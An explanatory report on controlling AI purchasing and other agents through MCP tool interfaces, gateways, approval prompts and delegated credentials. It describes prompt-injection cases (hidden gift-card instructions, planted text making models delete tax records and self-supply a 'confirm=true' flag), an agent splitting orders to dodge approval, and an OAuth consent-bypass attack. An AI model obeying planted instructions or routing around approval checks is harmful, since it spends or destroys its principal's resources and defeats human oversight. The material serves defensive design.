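# Controlling AI agents through the tool interfaces, APIs and payment systems they use

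## What agent-facing interfaces are and how they can control an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, not only by answering a user. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Today's agents run on large language models, which produce text, so another program has to accept an agent's request and carry out the action, such as moving money or deleting files. Very often, another company runs that program. An agent-facing interface is any channel through which such requests reach a service. Whoever runs the interface can refuse, limit, delay or record a request without having access to the model or judging its goals.

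### From text to action

A firm might use an agent to order office supplies from three approved suppliers, with spending limits of $200 an order and $1,000 a week. When a manager writes that the printer room is short of paper, the application around the model sends it the message and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can request, and the list gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments. One might be "place_order", with fields for the supplier, item, quantity and delivery address.

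The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in its fields. At this stage the order is still only text. The application picks the call out of the model's output and sends it to the program that offers the tool. That program contacts the supplier's computers, which book the order and charge the firm. A confirmation travels back the same way, and the model produces either another call or a message telling the manager that the paper is coming.

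The supplier's computers take such orders through an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of requests that one program accepts from others, with rules for their format. APIs are decades older than language models, and the supplier usually can't tell from a request to an ordinary API whether an agent, a simple script or a shopping app produced it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now hosts it. In the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the AI application is a "host" that connects to each "server", a program offering tools, and the two exchange messages in a fixed format. The server may run on the user's own machine or remotely on a company's computers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years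 of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but tool calls have risen too. ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though the foundation gives no base figure.

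Agents increasingly use tools that change things instead of only reading data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% to 65%. Most action tools do tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files. Tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception, because a single wrong call can lose money.

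A gateway is a program that sits between an agent and a service, inspects requests and applies rules to them. The purchasing firm might run one for all its agents. A payment rail is a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. The firm's order may therefore pass through the application, the gateway, the supplier's API and the payment rail, and a different party may run each of them.

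### Controls outside the model

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed framework for this approach. It defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with and affect the world. The paper gives this infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties an action to a particular agent, user or company, so that a supplier can find out whose agent placed an order. Interaction governs how an agent deals with others, for example through a layer that holds an unusual order until a manager approves it, or through separate channels for agent traffic. Response deals with harm once it has begun, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

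They contrast these controls with interventions on the AI system itself, such as fine-tuning, prompting and filtering the training data. They compare this to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. A roundabout slows every car, regardless of how well its driver was trained.

One reason to control agents through their interfaces is that training is still unreliable. Nobody has made language models fully resistant to manipulation, so a firm that wants an agent to handle its purchasing needs some assurance that does not depend on the model behaving well. According to Stein, how prone an agent is to misbehave depends on the underlying model, and its tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful action. An agent that can only analyse data may mislead the person who reads its analysis, but it cannot itself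 empty an account.

Interface controls do not remove the need to train models well, and Chan and colleagues treat the two as complements. Their paper lists proposals and reports no experiments. Some of the proposals work only if many organizations adopt them. For example, an agent's ID is no use to a supplier whose system cannot read it. Others, such as an approval step or an undo function, help even the first firm that installs them.

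In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects companies to supply most of what helps users control their own agents, including limited, revocable permissions and spending limits, because customers will prefer agents they can control. But a company that earns money from transactions may set the default spending limit too high. Companies have even less incentive to build controls against failures that spread across many firms, because few customers choose a product for those controls.

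### What makes an interface a control point

A control point is a place where an agent's action must pass and where someone can refuse, limit, delay or record it. Many interfaces don't meet this definition. Security engineers worked on a very similar problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, found that the operating systems of the day had controls meant to contain accidents, which gave little protection against a user who set out to defeat them. Test teams had broken into every system they tried. Anderson added that a failed attempt would not have shown whether a system was secure. The study panel concluded that designers had to build security in from the start.

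This work produced the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. *General reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea to Anderson's study and extends it to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". The US government's catalogue of security controls, in an entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, calls for a monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely.

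For an agent, "always invoked" means that every relevant action passes through the check. This is hard to ensure when an agent can take the same action by several routes. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive in three ways: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code and holds the right access tokens. A rule inside the Drive tool governs only the first. Likewise, if the purchasing agent has a browser and a saved company card, it can order from a supplier's public web shop without sending a request through the firm's gateway. A firm therefore has to investigate coverage, the share of an agent's consequential actions that pass through a given control point, and cannot determine it from the control's own logs.

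The agent must also be unable to alter the check. A $200 limit doesn't meet this requirement if it is in the model's instructions or in a settings file on a machine where the agent may edit files. A limit on the supplier's or the bank's computers does, unless someone breaks into them. Keeping the check small makes it easier to verify. An engineer can almost completely test a rule that refuses any order over $200, but nobody can do that for a second language model that judges whether an order looks reasonable, though such a model may catch things the simple rule misses.

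Finally, the check needs the information that the limit depends on. The $200 limit depends only on the price of one order, while the $1,000 weekly limit depends on the running total across all three suppliers. If each supplier enforced the weekly limit separately, the agent could spend $3,000 a week without failing any check. Only a point that all the orders pass through, such as the firm's gateway or the account that pays for them, can enforce the weekly limit.

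Even a well-placed gateway may read too little of a message. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, a kind of outer label, so that gateways can route, count and authorise calls without opening the message. A gateway that reads only the header can detect that the agent wants to place an order, but not the amount, which is in the body.

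Some dangers do not appear in any single request. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It works because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. In a blog post, maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) discuss what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak the data to whoever planted the text. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The maintainers write that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. A check limited to one tool's calls cannot assess that risk.

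### Descriptions of risk and enforced rules

According to the same post, MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only, potentially destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with outside parties. If a label is missing, the default is the riskiest case. But an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use an application could make of a label it could not trust. The designers decided to treat every label as a hint.

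An application can use hints to show a warning before a destructive call, or to skip the warning when a server it trusts marks the call as read-only. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers say of hints, "They aren't enforcement." A guarantee has to come from network controls, authorisation, or a sandbox, which is a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. A tool description that reads "for orders up to $200" is a hint to the purchasing agent, and enforcing that limit requires code on the server that rejects an order for $201. A rule can also rely on hints, as when a gateway blocks every tool labelled destructive until a manager approves, but it then works only if the labels are accurate.

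### How a service knows who sent a message

Rules that depend on who is making a request need protection against forgery, which today's controls mostly get from a few cryptographic techniques. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one digit of an order produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the sender. A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes in a secret key. If the firm and its supplier both hold the key *k*, the firm sends the order *m* with the tag HMAC(*k*, *m*), and the supplier recomputes the tag and compares. Either of them could have produced the tag, so it can't settle a dispute between them. A public-key signature can, because the firm signs with a private key that only it holds.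 Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the firm publishes, so a bank or a later auditor can verify the order without being able to forge one. The check shows that a person or program with the private key signed exactly this message, but not whether the signer was careful, honest or deceived.

### What can go wrong with the purchasing agent

The spending limits cap the loss even before anyone knows its cause. If the firm reviews its purchases every four weeks, it can lose up to about $4,000 before someone notices, provided that every order goes through a check that enforces the weekly limit. An interface can prevent more or less of that loss depending on what has gone wrong.

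An interface can stop a model's mistakes only when they break a rule. If the model orders ten cartons of paper when the manager wanted ten reams, the price comes to $450 and the check rejects the order. If it orders toner for the wrong printer at $80, the order satisfies every rule and goes through, because the request contains no information about what the manager wanted. The same limit applies to a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its requests look like any others unless they break a rule.

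Prompt injection is harder to stop because the request comes from the firm's own agent, with valid credentials. Suppose a supplier's product page contains hidden text telling agents to add gift cards and send them to a new address. An order to a fourth supplier would fail, as would one for $900, but an order for $180 of gift cards from an approved supplier would go through unless the firm has also restricted items or delivery addresses. A gateway that handles both what the agent reads and what it sends could at least tighten approvals after the agent opens an outside web page, whereas the supplier's API has no record of what the agent read. Chan describes how one injection on a supplier's website could hijack the agents at several businesses if they all use the same company's agent to manage inventory. Each firm would notice only the odd order placed by its own agent.

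An attacker who copies the firm's key from a leaked file can send orders from another computer without involving an agent, and the signatures will still verify. If only the firm's gateway enforces the limits, the attacker can bypass them by sending orders directly to the supplier. Limits that the supplier or the bank has attached to the key itself still apply. An unfamiliar network address or a burst of orders at night may be a sign of the theft, but neither proves it.

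The remaining case is a principal who means harm, such as a firm that orders goods it never intends to pay for. The agent works as instructed, and the firm can raise any limits it has set itself, so control has to come from the suppliers or the payment rail. They may need information from beyond a single account. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which US prosecutors accused someone of taking millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts. Checking each stream separately would have given little reason to refuse it, but linking the accounts to one person would have exposed the pattern.

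## How a tool call is checked before it runs

Suppose the firm runs one MCP server that offers place_order for all three suppliers, with a gateway in front of it. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can't enforce the purchasing agent's limit of $200 an order. But since July 2026, an MCP server can also have selected arguments copied into the headers, where ordinary web infrastructure can read them.

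### The tool's definition and the request

Before the agent can order anything, its application requests a list of tools from the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification allows a server to tailor this list to the caller's permissions, so the server can leave out place_order for an agent that isn't allowed to buy. Each entry includes an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types.

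The firm's schema might have arguments for the supplier, item, quantity, delivery site and amount in cents. The amount is in cents because MCP can copy text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers, but not decimals. The schema can also list the three permitted suppliers and cap the amount at 20,000 cents. An application can ignore these limits, so the server itself has to check each call against the schema.

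To have an argument copied into an HTTP header, the server adds the property x-mcp-header to it in the schema. If the property's value is "Supplier", the client, which is the part of the application that talks to the server, copies the argument into a header named Mcp-Param-Supplier. The model writes only the arguments. Servers can choose whether to use this feature, but the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification on web connections, requires every client to support it.

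When the agent orders paper for $145, the request has these headers:

| Header | Value | What a gateway can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Protocol-Version | 2026-07-28 | which version's rules apply |
| Mcp-Method | tools/call | the agent wants to run a tool |
| Mcp-Name | place_order | which tool |
| Mcp-Param-Supplier | northside-paper | who would get the money |
| Mcp-Param-Amount-Cents | 14500 | how much |

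The body holds the full call, including the item, quantity and delivery site. If the call succeeds, the server books the order and returns a result marked "complete", with text for the model and perhaps an order number.

### When the headers and the body disagree

Copying creates two versions of the same facts, and different machines act on each. Suppose an attacker has taken over the client and sends a request with $90 in the header and $450 in the body. The gateway reads the header and forwards the request, but the server reads the body and spends $450.

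MCP therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If a value differs, or a header is missing for an argument that the body contains, the server must reject the request with a HeaderMismatch error (code -32020).

The firm still has to close some gaps. When a call leaves out an optional argument, the client leaves out the header too, and the server has no mismatch to detect, so a gateway rule that refuses amounts above 20,000 would let through a call with no amount. The schema should make the amount compulsory, and the gateway should refuse any place_order call without an amount. Earlier versions of MCP had no comparison rule, so the specification recommends that gateways relying on these headers reject requests that declare an older version or no version. Servers on the user's own machine often exchange messages with the application directly, without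 web headers, so a gateway of this kind doesn't cover them.

Even when the header and body match, the amount can be wrong, because both come from what the model wrote. An injected instruction could make the agent write 9000 for goods that cost $450. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers warns of this and forbids servers and gateways from treating the values as trusted input for security decisions. The July release announcement, however, says gateways can authorise calls on headers directly. A gateway can safely use a header to refuse a call, but it needs other evidence before authorising one.

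The purchasing firm can fix this by defining the amount as the most that the server may pay. The server then gets the real price from the supplier and pays it only if it is within that limit, so the order fails if the agent understates the price.

### The gateway's decision

With that definition, the firm can write its rules as simple comparisons. The gateway rejects a call if the supplier is not one of the three, if the amount is missing or above $200, or if the order would take the week's total past $1,000. It forwards everything else. The server books orders under $100 at once and sends those from $100 to $200 to a manager for approval.

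Existing products can apply most such rules. According to the header proposal, all the major load balancers, which spread web traffic over several machines, can act on headers, as can nine of eleven popular rate-limiting products. These figures don't show how many firms have set the products up for MCP.

What the agent is told about a refusal also affects what it does next. MCP recommends that clients pass errors such as "value out of range" to the model, so that it can correct itself. An agent that learns of the $200 limit may ask the manager what to do about a $450 order, or it may split the order into three of $150, each of which would still need the manager's approval. If it split the order into five of $90, none would need approval, and only the weekly limit would restrict them.

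Headers also let load balancers, proxies and logging systems on the route easily record which supplier the firm uses and how much it spends. A machine that decrypts the traffic could have read the body too, but many monitoring tools can pick out headers without understanding MCP. The client encodes unusual characters in Base64, but anyone can decode them. The specification advises server developers not to mark passwords, access tokens or personal data for copying into headers. This is difficult for the firm because a delivery address may be an employee's home, yet the gateway needs it to catch gift cards being sent to a stranger. A site code such as "office-2" avoids the problem, since the gateway can check it against a list without exposing the address.

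### How a server waits for a person

The $145 order needs a manager's approval, and the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how the server gets it. The server answers the place_order call with a result marked "input_required", which ends that exchange. The result contains a question for the user and usually a string called requestState, in which the server stores what it will need later. The client shows the question to the manager, who accepts, declines or closes the window. The client then sends the place_order call again under a new request number, with the answer and the unchanged requestState. If the manager accepted, the server books the order.

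Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol needed a connection to stay open while the user decided, which was awkward for services that spread requests over many machines. In the protocol's July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the change will let the company's tools ask users before running a query that would delete data.

The requestState string passes through the client, so the server must treat it as something an attacker may have written. Without protection, someone could get approval for a $145 order and attach it to one for $190. The server can prevent this with a keyed hash:

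*tag* = HMAC(*k*, user ‖ expiry time ‖ hash of the order)

Here *k* is a key that only the server holds, and ‖ means the items are joined into one message. When the second request arrives, the server recomputes the tag from the order in that request. If the supplier, item or amount has changed, the tags don't match and the server refuses the request. The tag alone doesn't stop someone from sending the same approved order twice before it expires, so for purchases the server also has to keep a list of used approvals.

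The tag shows that the server asked about this order, but not that a person answered. The client writes the word "accept", and a compromised client can write it without asking anyone. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) includes a stronger method for sensitive matters. The server sends the user to a web page, and the answer doesn't pass through the client. If the manager has to log in there with a password that the agent doesn't have, the agent can't approve its own order.

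Confirmation also complicates the weekly limit. Both requests carry 14500 in the header, so a gateway that adds up requests would count $290 for a $145 order. The gateway has to count completed orders instead.

### Annotations: hints and contracts

The firm wrote place_order, so it knows which calls deserve a question. An application connected to a stranger's server knows much less. MCP's labels for tools, called annotations, are meant to help it. There are four, each true or false:

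| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | For place_order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | false | false |
| destructiveHint | changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | debatable |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | false, since a second call buys the goods twice |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties | true | true |

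By default, an unlabelled tool gets the riskiest value for each label. The labels are coarse, as the debatable entry shows. Placing an order adds a record and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly label the tool non-destructive even though it spends money.

In the designers' dispute over untrusted labels, Basil Hosmer went further than Spahr-Summers, arguing that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling all annotations hints, which lets each application decide how far to trust a given server. A "destructive" label is a reason for caution even when it comes from an untrusted server.

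The Model Context Protocol maintainers now have five proposals for additional annotations, including labels for secrets and for unsafe output. They suggest asking whether each one is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only when it is true is a contract, and they would put it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the running software, where it can be enforced. The firm's $200 limit is a contract by this test.

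Many servers provide no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers from the official MCP directory and found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on the 195 included servers had no annotations. Of the servers with tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Hand-picked samples show a lower share of unannotated tools because they contain many of the example servers that developers copy from, which do have annotations.

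*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted annotations on a larger set of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same directory. It found that annotations were widely used but too coarse for an agent that must recover from a failure. If the connection breaks just after the agent sends an order, idempotentHint can indicate that the agent should not send it again, but no annotation gives the agent a way to find out whether the order went through.

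### Why the risk depends on the session

The risk of place_order, like that of the tool that searches email, depends on what else happens in the session. A call to place_order is riskier after the agent has read a supplier's product page than when the agent acts on the manager's message alone.

To deal with this, a reader quoted in the maintainers' post suggests that the application mark a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content. From then on, the application would either block any action that could send data out or ask a person to approve it first. It could use openWorldHint to decide when to mark the session, since the hint identifies tools that may bring in outside text. In the example, every order placed after the agent visits an outside page would need approval, including those under $100.

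The application can best apply such a rule because it handles both the model's inputs and its outputs. A gateway handles only the traffic that passes through it. The July version also removed sessions from MCP, so each request is now independent. To connect a web page with a later order, a gateway has to match requests by the agent's credentials or by the optional trace fields in the body. If the agent reads the page in a built-in browser, the gateway may have no record of it.

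### Whether anyone is actually asked

MCP recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't specify whether the client or the server must ask for confirmation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of both. They searched 1,000 software repositories from the official directory, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random, for tools that could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 90% of these tools had no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Language models did most of the classifying. Two people independently checked 60 tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58 cases.

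A study of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits for building agents found that 32 had no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits. The maintainers' post describes asking the user for approval as the most common use of annotations, but in 39 of the 41, labeling a tool as destructive made no difference to an ordinary call.

Server and client developers often leave the checking of tool calls to each other. The developers of one mapping server switched off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server may also be unable to get confirmation, since many applications do not pass its requests on to the user, and the specification leaves open whether the server should then proceed or refuse. Of 168 destructive tools that request confirmation by default, 130 could still run when the request couldn't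 reach anyone. Thirty of these ran without confirmation, and the other 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply itself.

Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. Both figures count each application equally, however many people use it, so they do not measure the share of real tool calls that run without enforced approval.

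The same team tested what can happen when a prompt is missing. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete an old draft, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete tax records as well. Four low-cost models deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs. A fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, didn't delete them in any of its 240 runs. The experiment left out the strongest models, which may do better. In one version, the tool would delete only if the call included "confirm=true". Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, the models supplied it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. This suggests that a confirmation gives little protection against planted instructions if the model can supply it itself.

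### Approval fatigue

Applications could run fewer destructive tools without approval by prompting more often, but they would also ask about far more harmless actions. If every application asked before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, Yao and colleagues calculate that the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Counting the destructive tools that their search missed, the figure across all 41 applications and kits would be at least 10.6%. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

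People who face many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and file systems, and finds that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Incident reports leave out cases in which a prompt worked, so these numbers can't be used to calculate how often prompts fail.

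Other evidence supports this less directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early signs that people mostly supervise coding agents by quick, habitual judgement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, hypothesises that they review each request less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking the reviewer about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The paper does not test this on people.

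For example, suppose the purchasing firm's agent places 40 orders a week, including two bad ones, for $150 and $30. A manager who sees only the orders of $100 or more might catch 90% of the bad ones among them, so the expected loss is 0.1 × $150 + $30 = $45. If the manager has to approve all 40 and catches only half of the bad ones, the expected loss is 0.5 × $180 = $90. The result depends on how fast the manager's attention falls as the number of orders to review rises. The firm would have to measure this itself, for instance by adding test orders that a careful manager should refuse.

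The firm's limits also help keep the number of prompts down. With a weekly ceiling of $1,000, at most ten orders of $100 or more can go through. A hijacked agent could still flood the manager with orders that have to be declined, so the gateway should also cap the number of requests. The prompt should show the supplier, goods, price and delivery site in plain words, because a manager can't judge an order from a line of code.

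A second model can also reduce the number of approval prompts by reviewing the agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that commercial coding agents already combine such reviewers with reusable permission rules. It also cites a test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but because it can miss such cases, it is a poor replacement for a fixed spending limit.

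### Servers that do not check who is calling

If the server behind place_order doesn't require credentials, anyone who finds its address can bypass the gateway. Two 2026 studies measured how often MCP servers on the public internet lack this requirement.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched for servers using FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. They sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application limited access to an account. All 119 OAuth servers that they could fully test had at least one security flaw.

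In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans between 15 and 24 July, drawing candidates from eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, code repositories and MCP directories. The scans confirmed 640 servers. Padilla audited 414 of them and found authentication deficiencies in 380 (91.8%).

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers in the main result | 7,973 | 414 |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
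| No credential needed | 40.55% | 22.8% (106 of 464 in the 21 July scan) |

Much of the gap between 40.55% and 91.8% comes from different definitions. Padilla's 91.8% (380 servers) covers every server without OAuth, including those that require a fixed token or key. Counted that way, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would rise from 40.55% to 69.55%. Padilla at one point calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion, but found far fewer servers that ran tools without any credential.

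Sampling probably explains much of the rest. Padilla's audit excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the first message, which removed many of the better-protected ones. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in the 21 July scan, 193 were gone three days later.

Neither study provides a rate for MCP as a whole, because both leave out servers on users' own machines and private company networks, and both count an abandoned experiment the same as a busy service. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records. The purchasing firm could make the same mistake if it put its limits in the gateway but left the server behind it open, so it has to set the server to accept calls only from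 the gateway.

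## Giving an agent limited, delegated authority

Once the firm's server accepts calls only from the gateway, a stranger can't place orders directly, but the purchasing agent can still place them, and so can anyone who manages to steer it. The damage depends on how much authority the agent has and whose requests it uses that authority to carry out.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. Customers of a shared computer could run a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

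The customer didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did. The compiler used its own permission on the customer's behalf and had no way to distinguish it from the customer's.

A prompt-injected agent makes the same mistake. In the gift-card attack, the attacker has no access to the firm's money, but the agent does and spends it on the attacker's behalf. The agent is also more useful to an attacker than the compiler was. Hardy's customer could misuse one permission through one input field, whereas an attacker can use planted text to request any action the agent's tools allow.

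### Access lists and capabilities

The operating system in Hardy's story kept an access list with each resource, recording who could use it and how. When a program named a file, the system looked for the program on that file's list. In the billing accident, the customer supplied the file name, but the system checked the compiler's permission.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had proposed an alternative in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, each running program holds a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specific rights over it, such as the right to write to one file. A customer who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they can't trick the compiler into writing there.

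Mark Miller applied the idea to programming languages in his thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). In its object-capability model, one part of a program can act on another only if it holds a reference to that part, and it can't create a reference from a name. A developer using this model could give the purchasing agent an object that can only place orders with the three suppliers, instead of the password to the firm's account.

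Access lists make it easier for a firm to see who can spend from an account and to remove someone, whereas copies of a capability may be anywhere. Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that an issuer can hand out a forwarding object and later switch it off, though the issuer must then track who received which forwarder.

Capabilities make it practical to give each agent, or even each task, very little authority that could be misused. They don't prevent prompt injection on their own, because injected instructions can still trick an agent into placing orders if it holds a valid capability to do so.

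### Passing on less than one holds

Suppose the purchasing agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent that buys only printer paper. The sub-agent needs authority only to place orders of up to $50 with one supplier. Passing on a limited part of one's authority is called attenuation. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues designed a token for this in *Macaroons* (2014). Anyone who holds a macaroon can narrow the authority it grants by adding conditions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer.

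A macaroon uses the same keyed hash, HMAC, that protects messages between the firm and its suppliers. The issuer, here the firm's gateway, picks an identifier and hashes it with a secret key *K*. Each caveat is then hashed with the previous signature as the key:

*sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*sig*ᵢ = HMAC(*sig*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

| Step | Added by | Content | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | gateway | identifier "purchasing-481" | *sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
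| 1 | gateway | supplier is one of the approved three | *sig*₁ = HMAC(*sig*₀, *caveat*₁) |
| 2 | gateway | amount is at most $200 | *sig*₂ = HMAC(*sig*₁, *caveat*₂) |
| 3 | gateway | expires Friday at 18:00 | *sig*₃ = HMAC(*sig*₂, *caveat*₃) |
| 4 | purchasing agent | supplier is northside-paper | *sig*₄ = HMAC(*sig*₃, *caveat*₄) |
| 5 | purchasing agent | amount is at most $50 | *sig*₅ = HMAC(*sig*₄, *caveat*₅) |

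The purchasing agent's token consists of the identifier, the first three caveats and *sig*₃. The sub-agent receives the identifier, all five caveats and *sig*₅, but none of the earlier signatures. When the sub-agent places an order, the gateway recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *sig*₅. It then checks the order against every caveat.

To remove the $50 caveat, the sub-agent would have to present *sig*₄, but it has only *sig*₅, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse HMAC. It can't delete a caveat from the middle either, because every later signature depends on that caveat. The sub-agent can add a sixth caveat reading "amount is at most $500", and the signature will verify, but the order must still satisfy the other five.

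This protection disappears if the sub-agent can read the parent's token, for instance because both run in the same process or share a conversation history. The application around the models should therefore hold the tokens and add the caveats itself. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

Caveats that check only the current call can't enforce the firm's weekly limit of $1,000, because the token doesn't change as orders are placed. Twenty orders of $200 would each pass, for a total of $4,000. Enforcing the limit requires a record outside the token. The gateway can keep a running total under the identifier "purchasing-481", which every narrowed copy shares, so that orders from all the sub-agents count towards one sum. Birgisson and colleagues also allow a caveat that requires proof from a third party, and a budget service could issue that proof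 only after deducting the order from the remaining budget.

### What OAuth grants

Few services accept macaroons, and most use OAuth instead. The application sends the manager's browser to the supplier's authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. The manager logs in, sees the requested permissions on a consent screen and approves them. The server returns a short code, which the application exchanges for an access token that it attaches to every later call.

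Scopes tend to be coarse. One called "orders:write" might let an application place orders without limiting them to $200 or restricting delivery addresses. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details such as an amount, but only if the supplier supports it. The manager also consents only once, and the token then covers every order the scope allows until it expires or someone revokes it.

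The firm's MCP server can become a confused deputy. It connects several AI applications to the suppliers, and it may use the same ID with a supplier for all of them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. When the manager approves a legitimate application, the supplier's authorisation server stores a cookie in the manager's browser to record that consent. The attacker then registers a malicious application with the MCP server, gives their own website as the return address, and sends the manager a link. When the manager clicks it, the supplier's server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends an authorisation code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token. To prevent this, the MCP server must get the manager's consent for each application separately before it contacts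 the supplier.

A token should also work at only one service. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require clients to name the server they want a token for, and servers to refuse tokens issued for any other server. The security guidance forbids a server from passing the client's token on to the API behind it. If the same token worked at the supplier's API, an agent could use it there directly and bypass any limits in the firm's server.

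*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so that a service can verify that a caller is an AI agent, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The user would issue a signed credential stating the agent's identity, its permissions and any restrictions on where they apply.

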